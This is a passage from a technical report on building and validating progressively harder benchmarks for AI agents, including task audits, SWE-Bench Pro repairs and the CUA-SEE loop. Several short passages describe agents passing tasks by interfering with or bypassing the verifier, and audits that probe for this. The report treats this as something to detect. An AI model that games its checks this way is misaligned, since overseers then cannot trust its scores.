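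Opus 4.1 suggested additional settings, such as an uncooperative customer and information revealed gradually, and the team wrote the code for the feasible ones. With these, BeTaL came within 2 points of some medium and hard targets but did worse on the easy ones. *AutoGym* (2026) goes further by making the structure of the reasoning a setting. Each task gets one of three levels of complexity and a reasoning pattern within that level, and the list of patterns grows when failure analysis reveals a new one.

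### Comparing the methods

| | TRACE | BenchEvolver | BeTaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The question, to fit a newly explored path | The reference program, followed by the statement and tests | The settings of a task generator |
| Evidence that a task is solvable | A replay of every step and a model's review | Agreement between the reference program and answers that models derive from the statement | The generator's rules, which produce each task with its reference solution |
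| What controls difficulty | A model's judgement and an attempt without the path | The panel's pass rate | The gap between one model's score and a target |
| Main costs | Exploration, a replay and at least one fresh attempt per task | Up to ten proposals per seed, with eight panel attempts for each valid one | Building the generator, then 300 search attempts per airline target |
| Where artefacts can enter | Ambiguous questions, changing web pages and a shift to another skill | Wrong answers on large tests, time limits and faulty tasks that the panel fails | Bugs in the generator, settings that test the wrong skill and noise from small samples |

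A generator with settings is a good first choice for a benchmark like τ-bench. A team can change one setting at a time, such as Ana's bags, and measure its effect. BeTaL's designer often changes several settings at once, so the team would need to run these comparisons separately. Once models pass the hardest settings, changing the reference solution can produce tasks that the generator can't.

TRACE is better suited to open-ended web research, where nobody can list all the useful settings in advance. Its questions need an extra check, in which people who haven't seen the recorded path try to answer them from the text alone.

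## Checking that a harder task can be solved and is graded correctly

All of these methods sometimes produce broken variants. Agents' scores on these can look like their scores on hard variants, so a team has to check for faults separately. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort.

### Running the reference solution, then doing nothing

The reference solution should pass in the same environment and under the same verifier that the agents will face. If it fails, every model will probably score zero.

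One passing run of the reference solution isn't enough, because some faults are intermittent. Suppose a slow server makes the verifier reject correct work one time in five. A single run misses this fault 80% of the time, five runs miss it 33% of the time, and ten runs miss it 11% of the time. The fault looks like moderate difficulty in the scores, because even a perfect agent would have a pass^1 of 80% and a pass^3 of 51%.

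This check is weaker for tasks like those in τ-bench, where the verifier gets its target database by running the reference solution. The reference solution then passes as long as its calls run, even if they do the wrong thing. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a reduced version hosted at Princeton University, keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. Some of the other 24 had reference solutions that used the wrong passenger details or cancelled flights against the policy. An agent that follows the policy fails such a task, so the most careful models can get the lowest scores. Someone therefore has to compare every database write in the reference solution with the policy and the customer's request.

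An agent that does nothing should fail. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks on the original τ-bench. The tasks it passes, like the basic economy version of Ana's task, require an unchanged database. Such tasks can also make a later round look harder than it is. If the new round replaces tasks that call for a refusal with bookings, weak models can no longer pass by doing nothing, and their scores fall even if the bookings are easy.

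### Giving the agent a working environment

An agent can't show its ability if a download fails or the machine runs out of memory. Such faults usually cause a group of runs to end in an error after little or no work, whichever model is running. Faults that affect only some runs are harder to spot because they look like ordinary difficulty.

Grading can also fail. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of coding tasks from real software projects. For 253 tasks, the verifier had been testing more of the project than it needed to. Narrowing it to the relevant parts removed timeouts and out-of-memory failures.

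Time limits also need checking. Before releasing version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team ran its tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they seemed to need, then looked for limits that didn't affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, and the strongest models rarely or never run out of time.

### Solving the task from its instruction

The instruction, together with anything the agent can look up or ask about, should contain everything the verifier requires. One SWE-Bench Pro task asked for a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. The instruction said to use the folder name when the scanner couldn't read an application's name, and two agent setups did so, returning "Sample.app". The hidden test expected "Sample", because the reference solution removed ".app". No agent setup had passed the task before it was repaired. Once the instruction mentioned the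 ending, all five systems in the comparison passed.

When capable models give the same "wrong" answer and fail the same test, a likely cause is that the instruction leaves out a detail the test checks. If that detail has only two or three reasonable values, though, some agents will guess it correctly, and the task will look difficult rather than underspecified.

The reference solution can't reveal this fault because its author already knows the answer. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) recommends that a reference solution start with commands that investigate the problem and that an agent could also run. A solution that goes straight to the fix may depend on knowledge only the author has. For Ana's flight change, each argument must come from a source the agent can reach, and the same condition applies when removing a hint.

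Dan and colleagues used a stronger check for the instructions they repaired. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the repaired instruction alone. The team kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

To check that a conversational task can be solved, a person could take the agent's place, with the same policy and tools, while the user simulator plays the customer. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on emotional customers, did this for a selection of tasks that every model had failed in all its attempts, and the person completed them. It also replayed the reference solutions automatically and reviewed all 580 tasks by hand. The manual review found that 101 tasks, about one in six, needed correcting for problems the replay had missed.

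Some τ-bench tasks still had a version of Ana's two-card problem after the team's rewrites. *SABER* (2025) found retail tasks in which the customer says to pay with "the credit card" but has several on file. It also found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks.

### Accepting other correct solutions

A verifier may reject correct work because it differs from the reference solution. Bercovich describes a task about setting file permissions in Linux. Some of its tests checked whether the right users could perform the right actions, while others inspected the settings directly. Different settings with the same effect might have failed the tests that inspected them directly. A model that prefers a different method from the reference solution may fail repeatedly for this reason, and the ranking then partly reflects style.

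The blind solution also helps here, since its author probably made some different choices. For bookings, the short program described earlier can list every combination that satisfies the customer.

The verifier also has to reject incomplete work. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the agent had to add a cache, but the tests only covered error handling, so code that never stored anything passed. Some agents pass by interfering with the check. Teams can look for this by telling an agent to pass any way it can and then reading what it does. Bercovich cites an audit of five benchmarks for command-line agents in which more than 15% of tasks could be bypassed this way.

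These faults raise scores, so if a team fixes them between two rounds, scores will fall even though the tasks require the same work.

### The unsolved tasks in Terminal-Bench 3

Terminal-Bench keeps a record of every proposed task, including test runs and reviewers' comments. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) uses the records from version 3 to find out what a score of zero means. These records cover 639 tasks and 28,801 runs, including 1,605 runs of reference solutions, 1,309 empty submissions and 4,668 attempts to pass by any route. The team found 125 tasks with no honest pass, meaning no agent had passed in an ordinary run. It checked these tasks for faults in the order below and gave each one the first label that applied.

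| Label | Tasks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Broken reference solution | 14 | The author's own solution fails |
| Limited by infrastructure | 8 | Infrastructure caused at least half of the agents' failures |
| Passable only by bypassing the verifier | 4 | A saved file or other lasting evidence shows that the check can be defeated |
| Certified-unsolved candidate | 78 | Every recorded run of the reference solution passed |
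| Uncertified | 21 | No recorded run of the reference solution passed, and no other label applied |

Of the 125 tasks, 26 have a known fault, and there is too little evidence to tell whether another 21 do. A broken reference solution removes the main reason to believe that a task can be solved, although the task may still be solvable.

Two of the tasks show why a zero pass rate alone isn't enough to show that a task is hard. Agents failed *iron-codex* in all 33 runs, but its reference solution passed and infrastructure wasn't the main cause of the failures. The median failed run produced about 275,000 tokens, so the agents were at least doing a lot of work. Agents also failed all 18 runs of *pipeline-tied-weights*, but infrastructure problems ended each run before the agents had done any substantial work, so those failures tell us nothing about their ability.

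"Certified" is too strong a word for the 78 candidates. For 53 of them, the evidence is a single run of the reference solution, while the other 25 have two or more passing runs. The task author wrote both the reference solution and the tests, so both may reflect the same misunderstanding. Agents may also have got stuck on setup before reaching the intended problem. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest independent solutions as a stronger test.

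Some of the labels also depend on judgement. A panel of model judges agreed with the human label on 41 of 53 disputed runs. However, moving the infrastructure threshold slightly up or down changed the label of only one to three tasks.

At least 51 of the 125 audited submissions weren't in the first release of Terminal-Bench 3.0, which had only 74 tasks, so the audit doesn't give an error rate for the published benchmark. Its figures are more relevant to a team choosing from a large pool of new variants, much as the reviewers had to choose from these submissions.

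Those reviewers turned down 555 submissions. The audit compared their reasons with the average share of honest runs that passed:

| Main reason for rejection | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Too easy | 64% |
| Poor quality or faulty metadata | 45% |
| Verifier open to bypasses | 41% |
| Broken or inconsistent setup | 18% |
| Ambiguous or incomplete instruction | 17% |
| Tests too closely tied to one solution, or task too hard | 10% |

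A very high pass rate suggests an easy task, but a pass rate of 17% could come from an unclear instruction, a broken environment or real difficulty. A process that selected harder tasks by pass rate alone would accept all three. The figures are approximate because a language model assigned the reasons after reading each review once, and it gave only one label to a submission with several faults.

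### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a well-known benchmark, are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined these more closely, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken. In a separate review, with five engineers per task, engineers judged 249 broken. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so both may have missed some faults. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

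Dan and colleagues went through the whole benchmark and repaired 391 tasks and removed 89. That makes 480 of 731, or 66%.

| Main fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction never mentions | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the work or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
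| Verifier or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

In 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, often to stop the verifier from running unrelated tests. Many of those tasks may already have produced correct grades most of the time, so the 66% isn't the share of old grades that were wrong. The 141 tasks with unstated requirements are more worrying, because a good solution can fail them every time.

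The repairs followed a strict rule that the instruction must mention any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but shouldn't explain how to code it. Engineers didn't change tests to fit an instruction, and when the tests were at fault, they usually removed the task. This keeps the team from quietly lowering the standard, but it also discards tasks that better tests could have saved.

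Of 27 tasks that the team examined, 18 had not been solved by any earlier agent setup. With repaired instructions, all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. This success rate isn't typical of repairs, because the team found faults partly by looking at failed runs. But it shows that several strong models can all fail a task and then solve it after a small change in wording.

On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks, and at least one frontier system solves each of them. Those passes are good evidence that the tasks are possible, but they also leave the benchmark little room to measure the strongest models.

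### Auditing tasks with a model

Engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults in SWE-Bench Pro. Manual review would be too slow for a generator that produces hundreds of variants each round. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), a language model does the first review. It reads the instruction, environment, tests and reference solution, and must cite evidence for every fault it reports. It can also read records of agents' runs.

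The auditor has to imagine giving the instruction, without the tests, to five competent developers. If most of them would write solutions that the tests reject, the task has a fault. If the instruction is clear and the agent misreads it, makes a coding mistake or wastes its time, the agent is responsible for the failure. A task fault gets a severity of 1 if a developer could work around it with some effort, and 2 if it makes the task almost impossible to understand or grade fairly. A clear but very hard task gets 0.

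Wang and colleagues tested the auditor on 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently fixed. It found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. People also reviewed 56 of its serious findings from 12 benchmarks, and fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. Full agreement was 92% for 25 findings from SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor had also seen agents' runs.

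These results are good enough for a first review, but not for removing tasks automatically. Suppose 20 of 100 new variants are broken, the auditor finds two-thirds of them, and 73% of its warnings are correct. It would flag about 18 variants, 13 of them broken. Removing all 18 would leave 7 broken variants among 82, which cuts the broken share from 20% to about 8% but also loses 5 good variants. The two accuracy figures come from different samples, so this is only a rough guide.

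Dan and colleagues had a similar experience with their automatic audits, which flagged 200 tasks. Engineers found that the warnings were wrong for 45 of them, most often because the audit wrongly reported that an instruction gave away the solution. Reading failed runs was worth the extra effort because it uncovered 39 tasks that comparing the instructions with the tests had missed.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes another auditor that also works with or without agents' runs and attaches a confidence score to each finding. Wang and colleagues compared the two auditors on benchmarks with known faults. Their own found 15 of 24 faults in a set of biology tasks, while the other found 13, and both found 10 of 12 in a set of science tasks. The difference is too small to favour either auditor.

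Wang and colleagues' auditor reported serious faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks across 168 benchmarks, but the rate varied widely. In the 114 telecom tasks from τ²-bench, it reported no serious faults and minor ones in five tasks. In SWE-Bench Pro, it reported serious faults in 85 tasks and minor ones in another 142. Estimates of the share of faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro range from 12% to 66%, largely because teams defined faults differently, so a published share is hard to interpret without its definition of a fault.

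An audit that doesn't use agents' runs costs about $0.60 per task. A team can save money by removing easy tasks before the audit. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) makes 18 attempts at each candidate task and keeps it if at most six succeed. An AI auditor and human reviewers then examine the remaining tasks, and after repairs the final set has 82 tasks. As with TRACE's filter, removing easy tasks raises the share of broken ones, so filtering first works only if the audit is thorough.

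### Do strict checks throw away the hardest tasks?

Strict checks could make a benchmark easier if they mostly remove its hardest tasks. This risk is greatest when a task counts as valid only if a model has solved it. *ProgAgent* (2026), which generates tasks for training agents, has a model attempt each task eight times at each of four sizes. It keeps the task only if the model passes some attempts, but fewer than 80%, at every size. If the model's true success rate at one size is 5%, it will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time, and the task will be discarded. This is reasonable in training, where a model may learn little from a task it never solves, but in a benchmark it would remove the tasks most likely to be useful for the next generation of models.

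Most of the checks in this section don't need a model to solve the task. They can show that the reference solution passes, an empty solution fails and the environment works, even if every agent fails. *Anchor* (2026) also uses a mathematical solver to confirm that each generated task has a possible end state before any agent tries it. It rejected 732 sets of parameters to get 300 tasks. Easy tasks had the highest rejection rate, at about five for every task kept, compared with 2.8 for hard tasks and 1.5 for medium ones.

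Blind solutions are a less neutral check, since a person may also fail a valid task because it is too hard or takes too long. TASTE's trial runs with hints have the same problem, and rejected about a fifth of valid tasks. A failure in either check should lead to a closer look. *SearchArt* (2026), which generates web-search questions, sends questions with zero passes for stronger checks because they may be either too hard or faulty.

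It's hard to measure how much easier validation makes a benchmark, because scores on broken tasks aren't reliable. *EComAgentBench* (2026), a set of shopping tasks, rejected 259 of 921 candidates. Adjusting the scores on the remaining tasks to match the original mix of customer requests changed no model's score by more than 0.5 points. The checks therefore probably didn't remove mainly the harder types of request, but they could still have removed the harder tasks within each type.

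Many tasks that fail validation can be repaired instead of discarded. In *FACET* (2026), which generates command-line tasks, 2,856 of 7,446 candidates passed validation at the first attempt, and repairs saved another 3,222, more than doubling the final set. A repaired task needs new scores. Terminal-Bench re-runs the agents if the instruction or environment has changed, but can regrade their stored work if only the verifier has changed.

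The objection is strongest for tasks that nobody has solved but that have no clear fault. Deleting them could remove real difficulty, while counting them as hard could reward a generator for writing broken tasks. A team can keep them in a separate set, publish the evidence for each one, and leave them out of the main score until an independent solution passes.

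## Raising difficulty over successive rounds

A variant that passes its checks can serve as the seed task for a harder one. Repeating this costs little, but each round is another chance for the tasks to change subject or for a fault to pass as difficulty. A difficulty ratchet reduces that risk by testing each variant before keeping it. One round has seven steps:

1. Score the current tasks. Every model in the target panel attempts each task several times, and the team stores the transcripts.
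2. Diagnose the results. Set aside runs that ended in an infrastructure fault, then find the tasks that the panel passes too easily.
3. Propose variants. For each easy task, write a few versions that each add one named demand.
4. Validate them. Repair or discard any variant that an agent can't solve or the verifier grades wrongly.
5. Re-score. The panel attempts the variant and the old task under the same evaluation method.
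6. Accept the variant if p_old − p_new ≥ δ and p_new ≥ f. Here p is the panel's pass rate, δ is the smallest drop that counts and f is a floor. Valid variants below the floor go into a separate set of unsolved tasks.
7. Stop, or return to step 1 with the accepted variants as seed tasks.

Suppose the panel passes Ana's flight change in 15 of 16 attempts. A variant adds her two bags and a $60 budget, and the panel passes it in 9 of 16. The pass rate has dropped by 0.375, so with δ = 0.25 and f = 0.1 the ratchet accepts the variant, and the next round starts from it.

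BenchEvolver comes close to this procedure. None of the loops below requires the pass rate to fall by a set amount from the old task to its variant. Some compare a model's score on the variant with a fixed threshold, some rely on a model's estimate of difficulty, and others don't check that each variant is harder.

### The panel and the threshold

If the same panel of models attempts every version, a change in the pass rate can't come from a change of models, but the tasks may gradually become specific to those models' weaknesses. Updating the panel keeps up with new releases, but a stronger panel can hide a rise in difficulty, and a weaker one can make unchanged tasks look harder. A reasonable compromise is to fix the panel for several rounds and, when it has to change, run the old and new panels once on the same tasks.

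*CODA-BENCH* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) changes the panel of models that attempts a task between revisions of that task. Each of its 1,009 data-analysis questions requires an agent to find the right files among hundreds. Three models, drawn at random from a pool of four, try each version once, and the fourth writes the next version. This stops the tasks from targeting one model, but the draw can change the solve rate. If three of the four models always solve a question and the other never does, the solve rate is 67% when the draw includes the weak model and 100% when it doesn't. The loop treats 100% as too easy and 67% as hard enough, so a rewrite that left the difficulty unchanged could appear to have made the question harder.

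The drop in pass rate required to accept a variant has to exceed the sampling noise, which is difficult when the generator gets many tries. Suppose an agent's true pass rate on a seed task is 75%, and the ratchet accepts any variant that the agent passes in at most four of eight attempts. A variant that is no harder than the seed meets this rule 11% of the time. If the generator tries ten such variants, there is a 70% chance that at least one is accepted. Requiring a successful variant to meet the rule again in eight fresh attempts cuts that chance to 12%.

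### Replacing tasks or adding to them

Replacing old tasks keeps the benchmark's size and running cost constant, while adding new tasks alongside them costs more but preserves a record of what earlier models could do. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping old tasks to compare new results with earlier ones and to check that newer models haven't lost an ability. Their benchmark has 300 tasks in a simulated household, where agents with different private information have to coordinate.

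A mixed approach replaces the easy tasks and keeps the others unchanged. That suits a training set, but a benchmark's average score then depends on both how many tasks changed and how much harder they became. It's better to freeze each round as its own version and report scores on the new variants separately.

### CUA-SEE

*Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, November 2026) describes CUA-SEE, one of the most fully documented loops for making benchmarks harder. It starts with 100 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that use desktop software. Each task begins a lineage, which gets one new version per round for four rounds. Five agents attempt every version, with a limit of 50 steps. The results of Kimi-K2.6, Seed-2.1-Pro and Gemini-3.5-Flash guide the next round, but those of Qwen-3.7-Plus and GPT-5.5 don't.

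The loop first decides which runs count as evidence. A valid success or failure does, a run that reaches the step limit counts as incomplete, and a run that fails because of the setup counts as invalid. It then puts each source task into one of six classes, using the agents' scores, how their runs ended and how much their routes differed:

- universally easy;
- mostly mastered;
- discriminating;
- universally hard;
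- unstable;
- confounded, when something other than ability may explain the result.

The class limits how much harder the next version may be. Using several agents also makes it less likely that the next round targets one agent's odd mistake.

Every version must keep the lineage anchor, which is the core demand of the original task. (An anchor task is something different, a task that stays unchanged across rounds.) For Ana, the lineage anchor might be "find a flight that meets the customer's conditions and change the booking within the policy". The date, the number of passengers and the supporting requests could all change. A new version can be more difficult, cover more software features, move the core demand to a new setting, or combine these. A version that moves it to a new setting must also add a demand that the verifier can measure.

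A candidate then has to pass five gates:

- it keeps the lineage anchor;
- it isn't materially easier overall;
- an agent can finish it within the step limit;
- it has a single final state that the verifier can observe;
- evidence from several agents justifies the change.

The loop also rejects any candidate that needs more than 85% of the step limit (42 steps here). It ranks the remaining candidates by criteria such as feasibility, added difficulty and how natural they seem. Each chosen version gets its own verifier, with checks kept, changed, removed or added as the task requires.

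None of these gates requires the agents to do worse on the new version. CUA-SEE therefore avoids collecting variants that agents failed by bad luck, but it can't guarantee that each version is harder than the last.

### Four rounds of CUA-SEE

The table starts at round 1 because the original tasks in round 0 used a different kind of verifier. Scores include partial credit, and a full pass means the agent met every check.

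| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, five agents | 60.6 | 59.7 | 54.0 | 47.5 |
| Average full-pass rate (%) | 35.8 | 31.8 | 23.0 | 16.4 |
| Average steps per run | 27.4 | 32.7 | 37.4 | 39.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 score | 64.8 | 66.6 | 58.9 | 53.6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 full-pass rate (%) | 41 | 32 | 22 | 19 |

Most of the fall in the average score came in rounds 3 and 4. The average barely moved in round 2. Kimi's score rose by 1.8 points in that round even though its full-pass rate fell by 9 points, because its average credit on the tasks it didn't fully pass rose from about 40% to 51%.

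Adding requirements can lower the full-pass rate without lowering the average score, even if no single requirement gets harder. Suppose an agent meets each check 85% of the time, independently. With three checks per task, its average score is 85% and its full-pass rate is 61%. With six, the average is still 85%, but the full-pass rate drops to 38%. A ratchet for long tasks should therefore track both measures. In round 2, GPT-5.5's score rose from 56.0 to 58.3 and its full-pass rate from 31% to 37%, so the new versions may really have been easier for that agent.

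Difficulty also grew unevenly across programs. The next table gives the five agents' average score in each program. The round 0 pass rates imply the task counts.

| Program | Tasks | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (web browser) | 10 | 76.6 | 76.7 | 86.1 | 71.1 |
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 18 | 62.6 | 57.7 | 44.9 | 35.5 |
| Impress (slides) | 17 | 79.2 | 67.3 | 57.9 | 50.6 |
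| Writer (documents) | 13 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 41.6 | 40.3 |
| GIMP (images) | 14 | 51.3 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 42.5 |
| VS Code (code editor) | 13 | 65.4 | 62.5 | 54.9 | 50.9 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 7 | 34.4 | 46.6 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| VLC (media player) | 8 | 50.2 | 57.1 | 56.9 | 57.3 |

Chrome tasks stayed easy and had their highest average score in round 3. Thunderbird and VLC scores rose between rounds 1 and 4, but with only seven or eight tasks per application, those changes could be noise. Calc and Impress account for about three-quarters of the overall fall in scores. The result is therefore much better evidence that spreadsheet and slide tasks got harder than that desktop tasks in general did. A team that saw this pattern after round 2 could have put more effort into the browser tasks.

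Like ToolSpace's tool calls, the longer runs are weak evidence of harder work. They are also more likely to reach the step limit. Qwen averaged 47.1 steps in round 4, so at most 29% of its runs can have ended within 40 steps. Some of its failures may be due to the limit, and a few runs with a higher limit would show how many.

Qwen is the only agent here that meets the usual standard for a held-out model. Wang and colleagues also describe GPT-5.5 as held out, but they used it to write the tasks and verifiers. Qwen's score fell by 13.4 points between rounds 1 and 4, matching the average fall for the three agents that guided the loop. The new versions were therefore also harder for an agent whose results had not shaped them.

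### Searching up and down around one agent's limit

CUA-SEE has a separate mode that looks for the point where one agent starts to fail. It rates each task from 0 to 5 on seven demands:

- handling many items consistently;
- entering exact values;
- finding the right target;
- reasoning from the current state;
- following a procedure;
- combining features;
- checking the result and avoiding side effects.

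Each test focuses on one demand and limits the others. The next test is harder after a clean pass and easier after a clean failure. If the result is partial or the agent runs out of steps, the loop removes other sources of difficulty or repeats the test.

Suppose an agent succeeds when Ana has three reservations to change and fails when she has ten. On the scale for handling many items, two or three items is level 2, four to six is level 3, and seven to twelve is level 4. The next task would be at level 3. If the agent passes, its limit probably lies between levels 3 and 4.

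Wang and colleagues ran this search for four rounds with Kimi and three each with Seed and Gemini, using 100 tasks per round. Gemini was good at exact values and at finding targets, but struggled with large numbers of items. Seed had more trouble with dragging and scrolling. These profiles help developers, but they can't rank agents, because each agent gets its own tasks. Neighbouring levels may also use different programs, so a drop from one level to the next doesn't prove that the rated demand caused it. If an agent passes 70% of the time at some level, a single test there has a 30% chance of sending the search in the wrong direction unless someone repeats it.

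### Using records of failure

Other loops differ mainly in what information the generator receives about earlier runs. *EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divides cybersecurity tasks into four phases, from reconnaissance to capturing the flag, a hidden string that proves the attack worked. In the first round, eight models averaged 89% of the available points for reconnaissance and 42% for the final phase. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 and GPT-5.6-Terra both scored about 92% in reconnaissance, but 27% and 77% respectively in the exploitation phase. A total score would show that one model is better, but not which phase the next task should target.

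EvoProbe identifies the phase where failed runs most often stop and summarises what successful and unsuccessful runs did. The generator then designs new tasks around that phase. Each candidate task must run correctly, a designated model must at least partly fail it, and it must pass a review in which people make the final decision. Over two rounds, 66 of 169 candidates were kept, and all eight models scored lower on the second round's tasks.

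The diagnosis uses only one of each model's three runs at a task, and it chooses a successful run if there is one. It therefore misses the failures of a model that succeeds once and fails twice. Reading a failed run as well would fix this.

Juneja and colleagues give their generator existing tasks as examples and leave it to infer what made them difficult. The target models failed 80% of these examples, or 90% for the hard half of the benchmark. Before accepting a task, the loop gives every agent all the private information and checks that they can complete it. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were physically impossible even with full information.

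*Skill2Env* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a library of 100 ways to make a task harder. Each has a setting for its strength, such as the number of sources that hold the necessary facts or the share of irrelevant passages. When a fixed solver scores above 0.7, a model reads the run, finds the challenges the solver handled well, and strengthens them or adds another from the library. It excludes evidence from faulty tasks or grading errors.

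The team ran a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on every version of 500 tasks that had been hardened twice. The share of tasks with full credit fell from 48.4% on the original versions to 24.8% after one round and 15.4% after two. The tasks had qualified for hardening because the solver did well on them, which may partly have been luck, but that luck is less likely to explain a fall in another model's results.

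Agashe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Agent Interfaces*, make easy tasks harder "without tightening the scoring". Their system, Agent S4, improves the tools an agent works with, and it needs training tasks that the agent can't already do easily. A designer model rewrites the easy ones, for example by spreading the work over several programs or showing the target in an image instead of describing it. Another model audits each rewrite, and the tasks then stay fixed while the tools change.

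This rule should apply to benchmarks too, since a narrower tolerance lowers scores without adding work. New work still needs new checks. If Ana adds two bags, the verifier has to check for them, but its check on her flight should accept exactly what it accepted before.

Zhang and colleagues also use failures to look for defects. When all three sampled models solve a question, the generator analyses their solutions and writes a harder version. When none of them solves it, the generator checks whether the question is faulty, ambiguous or truly difficult, and repairs it if it is faulty or ambiguous. Of 1,395 candidate questions, 742 passed this stage directly, 411 passed after revision and 242 did not pass. Human reviewers then accepted 1,009.

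The published example shows why people still need to review the results. A question about TV shows first mentioned splitting a column called "listed_in", and all three models solved it. The final version asks only for the five most common "genres", and one of three models failed it, in a single attempt. The rewrite only removes hints, though the team presents this as added difficulty. The column name also helped identify the right dataset, so if the file system contains another list of TV shows with genres, the new question may have two defensible answers.

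### Evaluation or training

| Loop | Purpose | What leads to a new or revised task | What the generator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUA-SEE | Evaluation | The class of each task across three agents | Runs from those agents and a list of features already covered |
| EvoProbe | Evaluation | The start of a new round | The weakest phase and patterns of success and failure |
| EnactToM | Evaluation | The start of a new round | Example tasks, mostly ones that the target models failed |
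| CODA-BENCH | Evaluation | All three models solve the task, or none does | Their solutions or failed attempts |
| Skill2Env | Training | A score above 0.7 | The run and a library of challenges |
| Agent S4 | Training | The agent finds the task too easy | Challenge types common in OSWorld 2.0 |

A loop needs stronger evidence that its tasks are sound when it produces a benchmark than when it produces training data. Training data can include some bad tasks, because the team can test the trained agent elsewhere. *Skill2Env* tests its trained agents on seven existing benchmarks. With equal amounts of training data, the average score was 40.58 after training on the original tasks, 42.51 with one round of hardening and 42.87 with two. A benchmark has no such outside test of whether its new tasks are better, so each task has to be sound.

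### How a ratchet goes wrong

Drift from the original skill is hard to notice because each variant resembles the one before it. Ana's flight-change task could add a receipt to check, then a scanned receipt, then a damaged scan, until most failures come from reading images. A reviewer should compare each variant with the first seed task as well as its parent. CUA-SEE's lineage anchors serve this purpose, although a language model decides whether a new version keeps the anchor.

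EnactToM may contain an example of drift. Gemini-Pro's success rate fell from 39.2% on the standard tasks to 6.7% on the hard ones, but its accuracy on questions about what the other agents knew rose from 27.5% to 63.3%. All six other models also improved on these questions. Juneja and colleagues argue that models can report what their partners know without being able to act on it. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the questions became easier. Some of the added difficulty may lie in planning or in rationing messages.

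A loop can also keep reusing one trick. If decoy flights without free seats work well in round 1, the generator may put one in every variant, and an agent that learns to check seats will then pass them all. EnactToM's generator could choose freely among six kinds of constraint, but all 300 tasks restrict which rooms agents can enter and how many messages they can send, and only five use linked objects that change state together. Some concentration makes sense in a benchmark about private information, but this much leaves the rarer constraints almost untested. Limiting how many variants may use each kind of edit would help, as would keeping a shared record of what the tasks cover. CUA-SEE keeps such a record, and its number of distinct software operations grew from 127 in round 0 to 464 in round 4.

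Defects accumulate for a similar reason. If 5% of rewrites introduce a fault and later rounds never remove it, about 19% of lineages will be faulty after four rounds. Loops usually rewrite only easy tasks, which makes this worse because they don't revisit a broken task that every model fails. Using failed tasks as examples for the generator can also spread defects. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks are broken, and models fail all of those and half of the rest. Broken tasks then make up 18% of the failures that the generator might imitate. The diagnosis step in CODA-BENCH helps because it sends the loop back to tasks with no passes.

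Repeatedly raising difficulty can produce tasks that no current model solves reliably, even if the tasks have no defects. On EnactToM's hard tasks, none of the seven models solved any task in all three runs. Among the four models with complete results, average success rates ranged from 12.5% to 42.5% on the standard tasks and from 3.3% to 6.7% on the hard ones. Better models could score much higher on the hard tasks, but these tasks hardly distinguish between current models.

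CODA-BENCH is inconsistent about questions that no model solves. Its main text sends difficult but solvable questions to human reviewers, while its pseudocode rejects any unsolved question unless the generator finds a defect to repair. The pseudocode's rule would discard valid questions that belong in the separate set of unsolved tasks.

### When to stop

A fixed number of rounds is useful for limiting spending, but a benchmark team should not continue just because rounds remain. It should stop when the panel's scores are spread out within a useful range, or when several proposals in a row produce no acceptable variant. It should pause if a sample of accepted tasks contains more faults than the previous round's sample, or if many runs reach the step limit.

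In CUA-SEE, the gap between the best and worst agents' scores grew from 8.8 points in round 1 to 9.6 in round 4, but the gap in full passes narrowed from 10 points to 6. Wang and colleagues report that the tasks became more informative, as measured by the average of 4p(1 − p), where p is a task's mean score across agents. That measure is highest when p is one half, even if all five agents score exactly one half and the task separates none of them. The later rounds left more room for stronger agents, but did little to help rank the five agents tested.

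## Separating harder tasks from a changed evaluation method

A new round often changes the evaluation method as well as the tasks. The team may switch to a newer user simulator, update the harness or write new verifiers, and the fall in scores then combines the effects of the new tasks and the new method. A crossed test, in which the same model attempts both the old and new tasks under both the old and new methods, can separate these effects.

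### The crossed test

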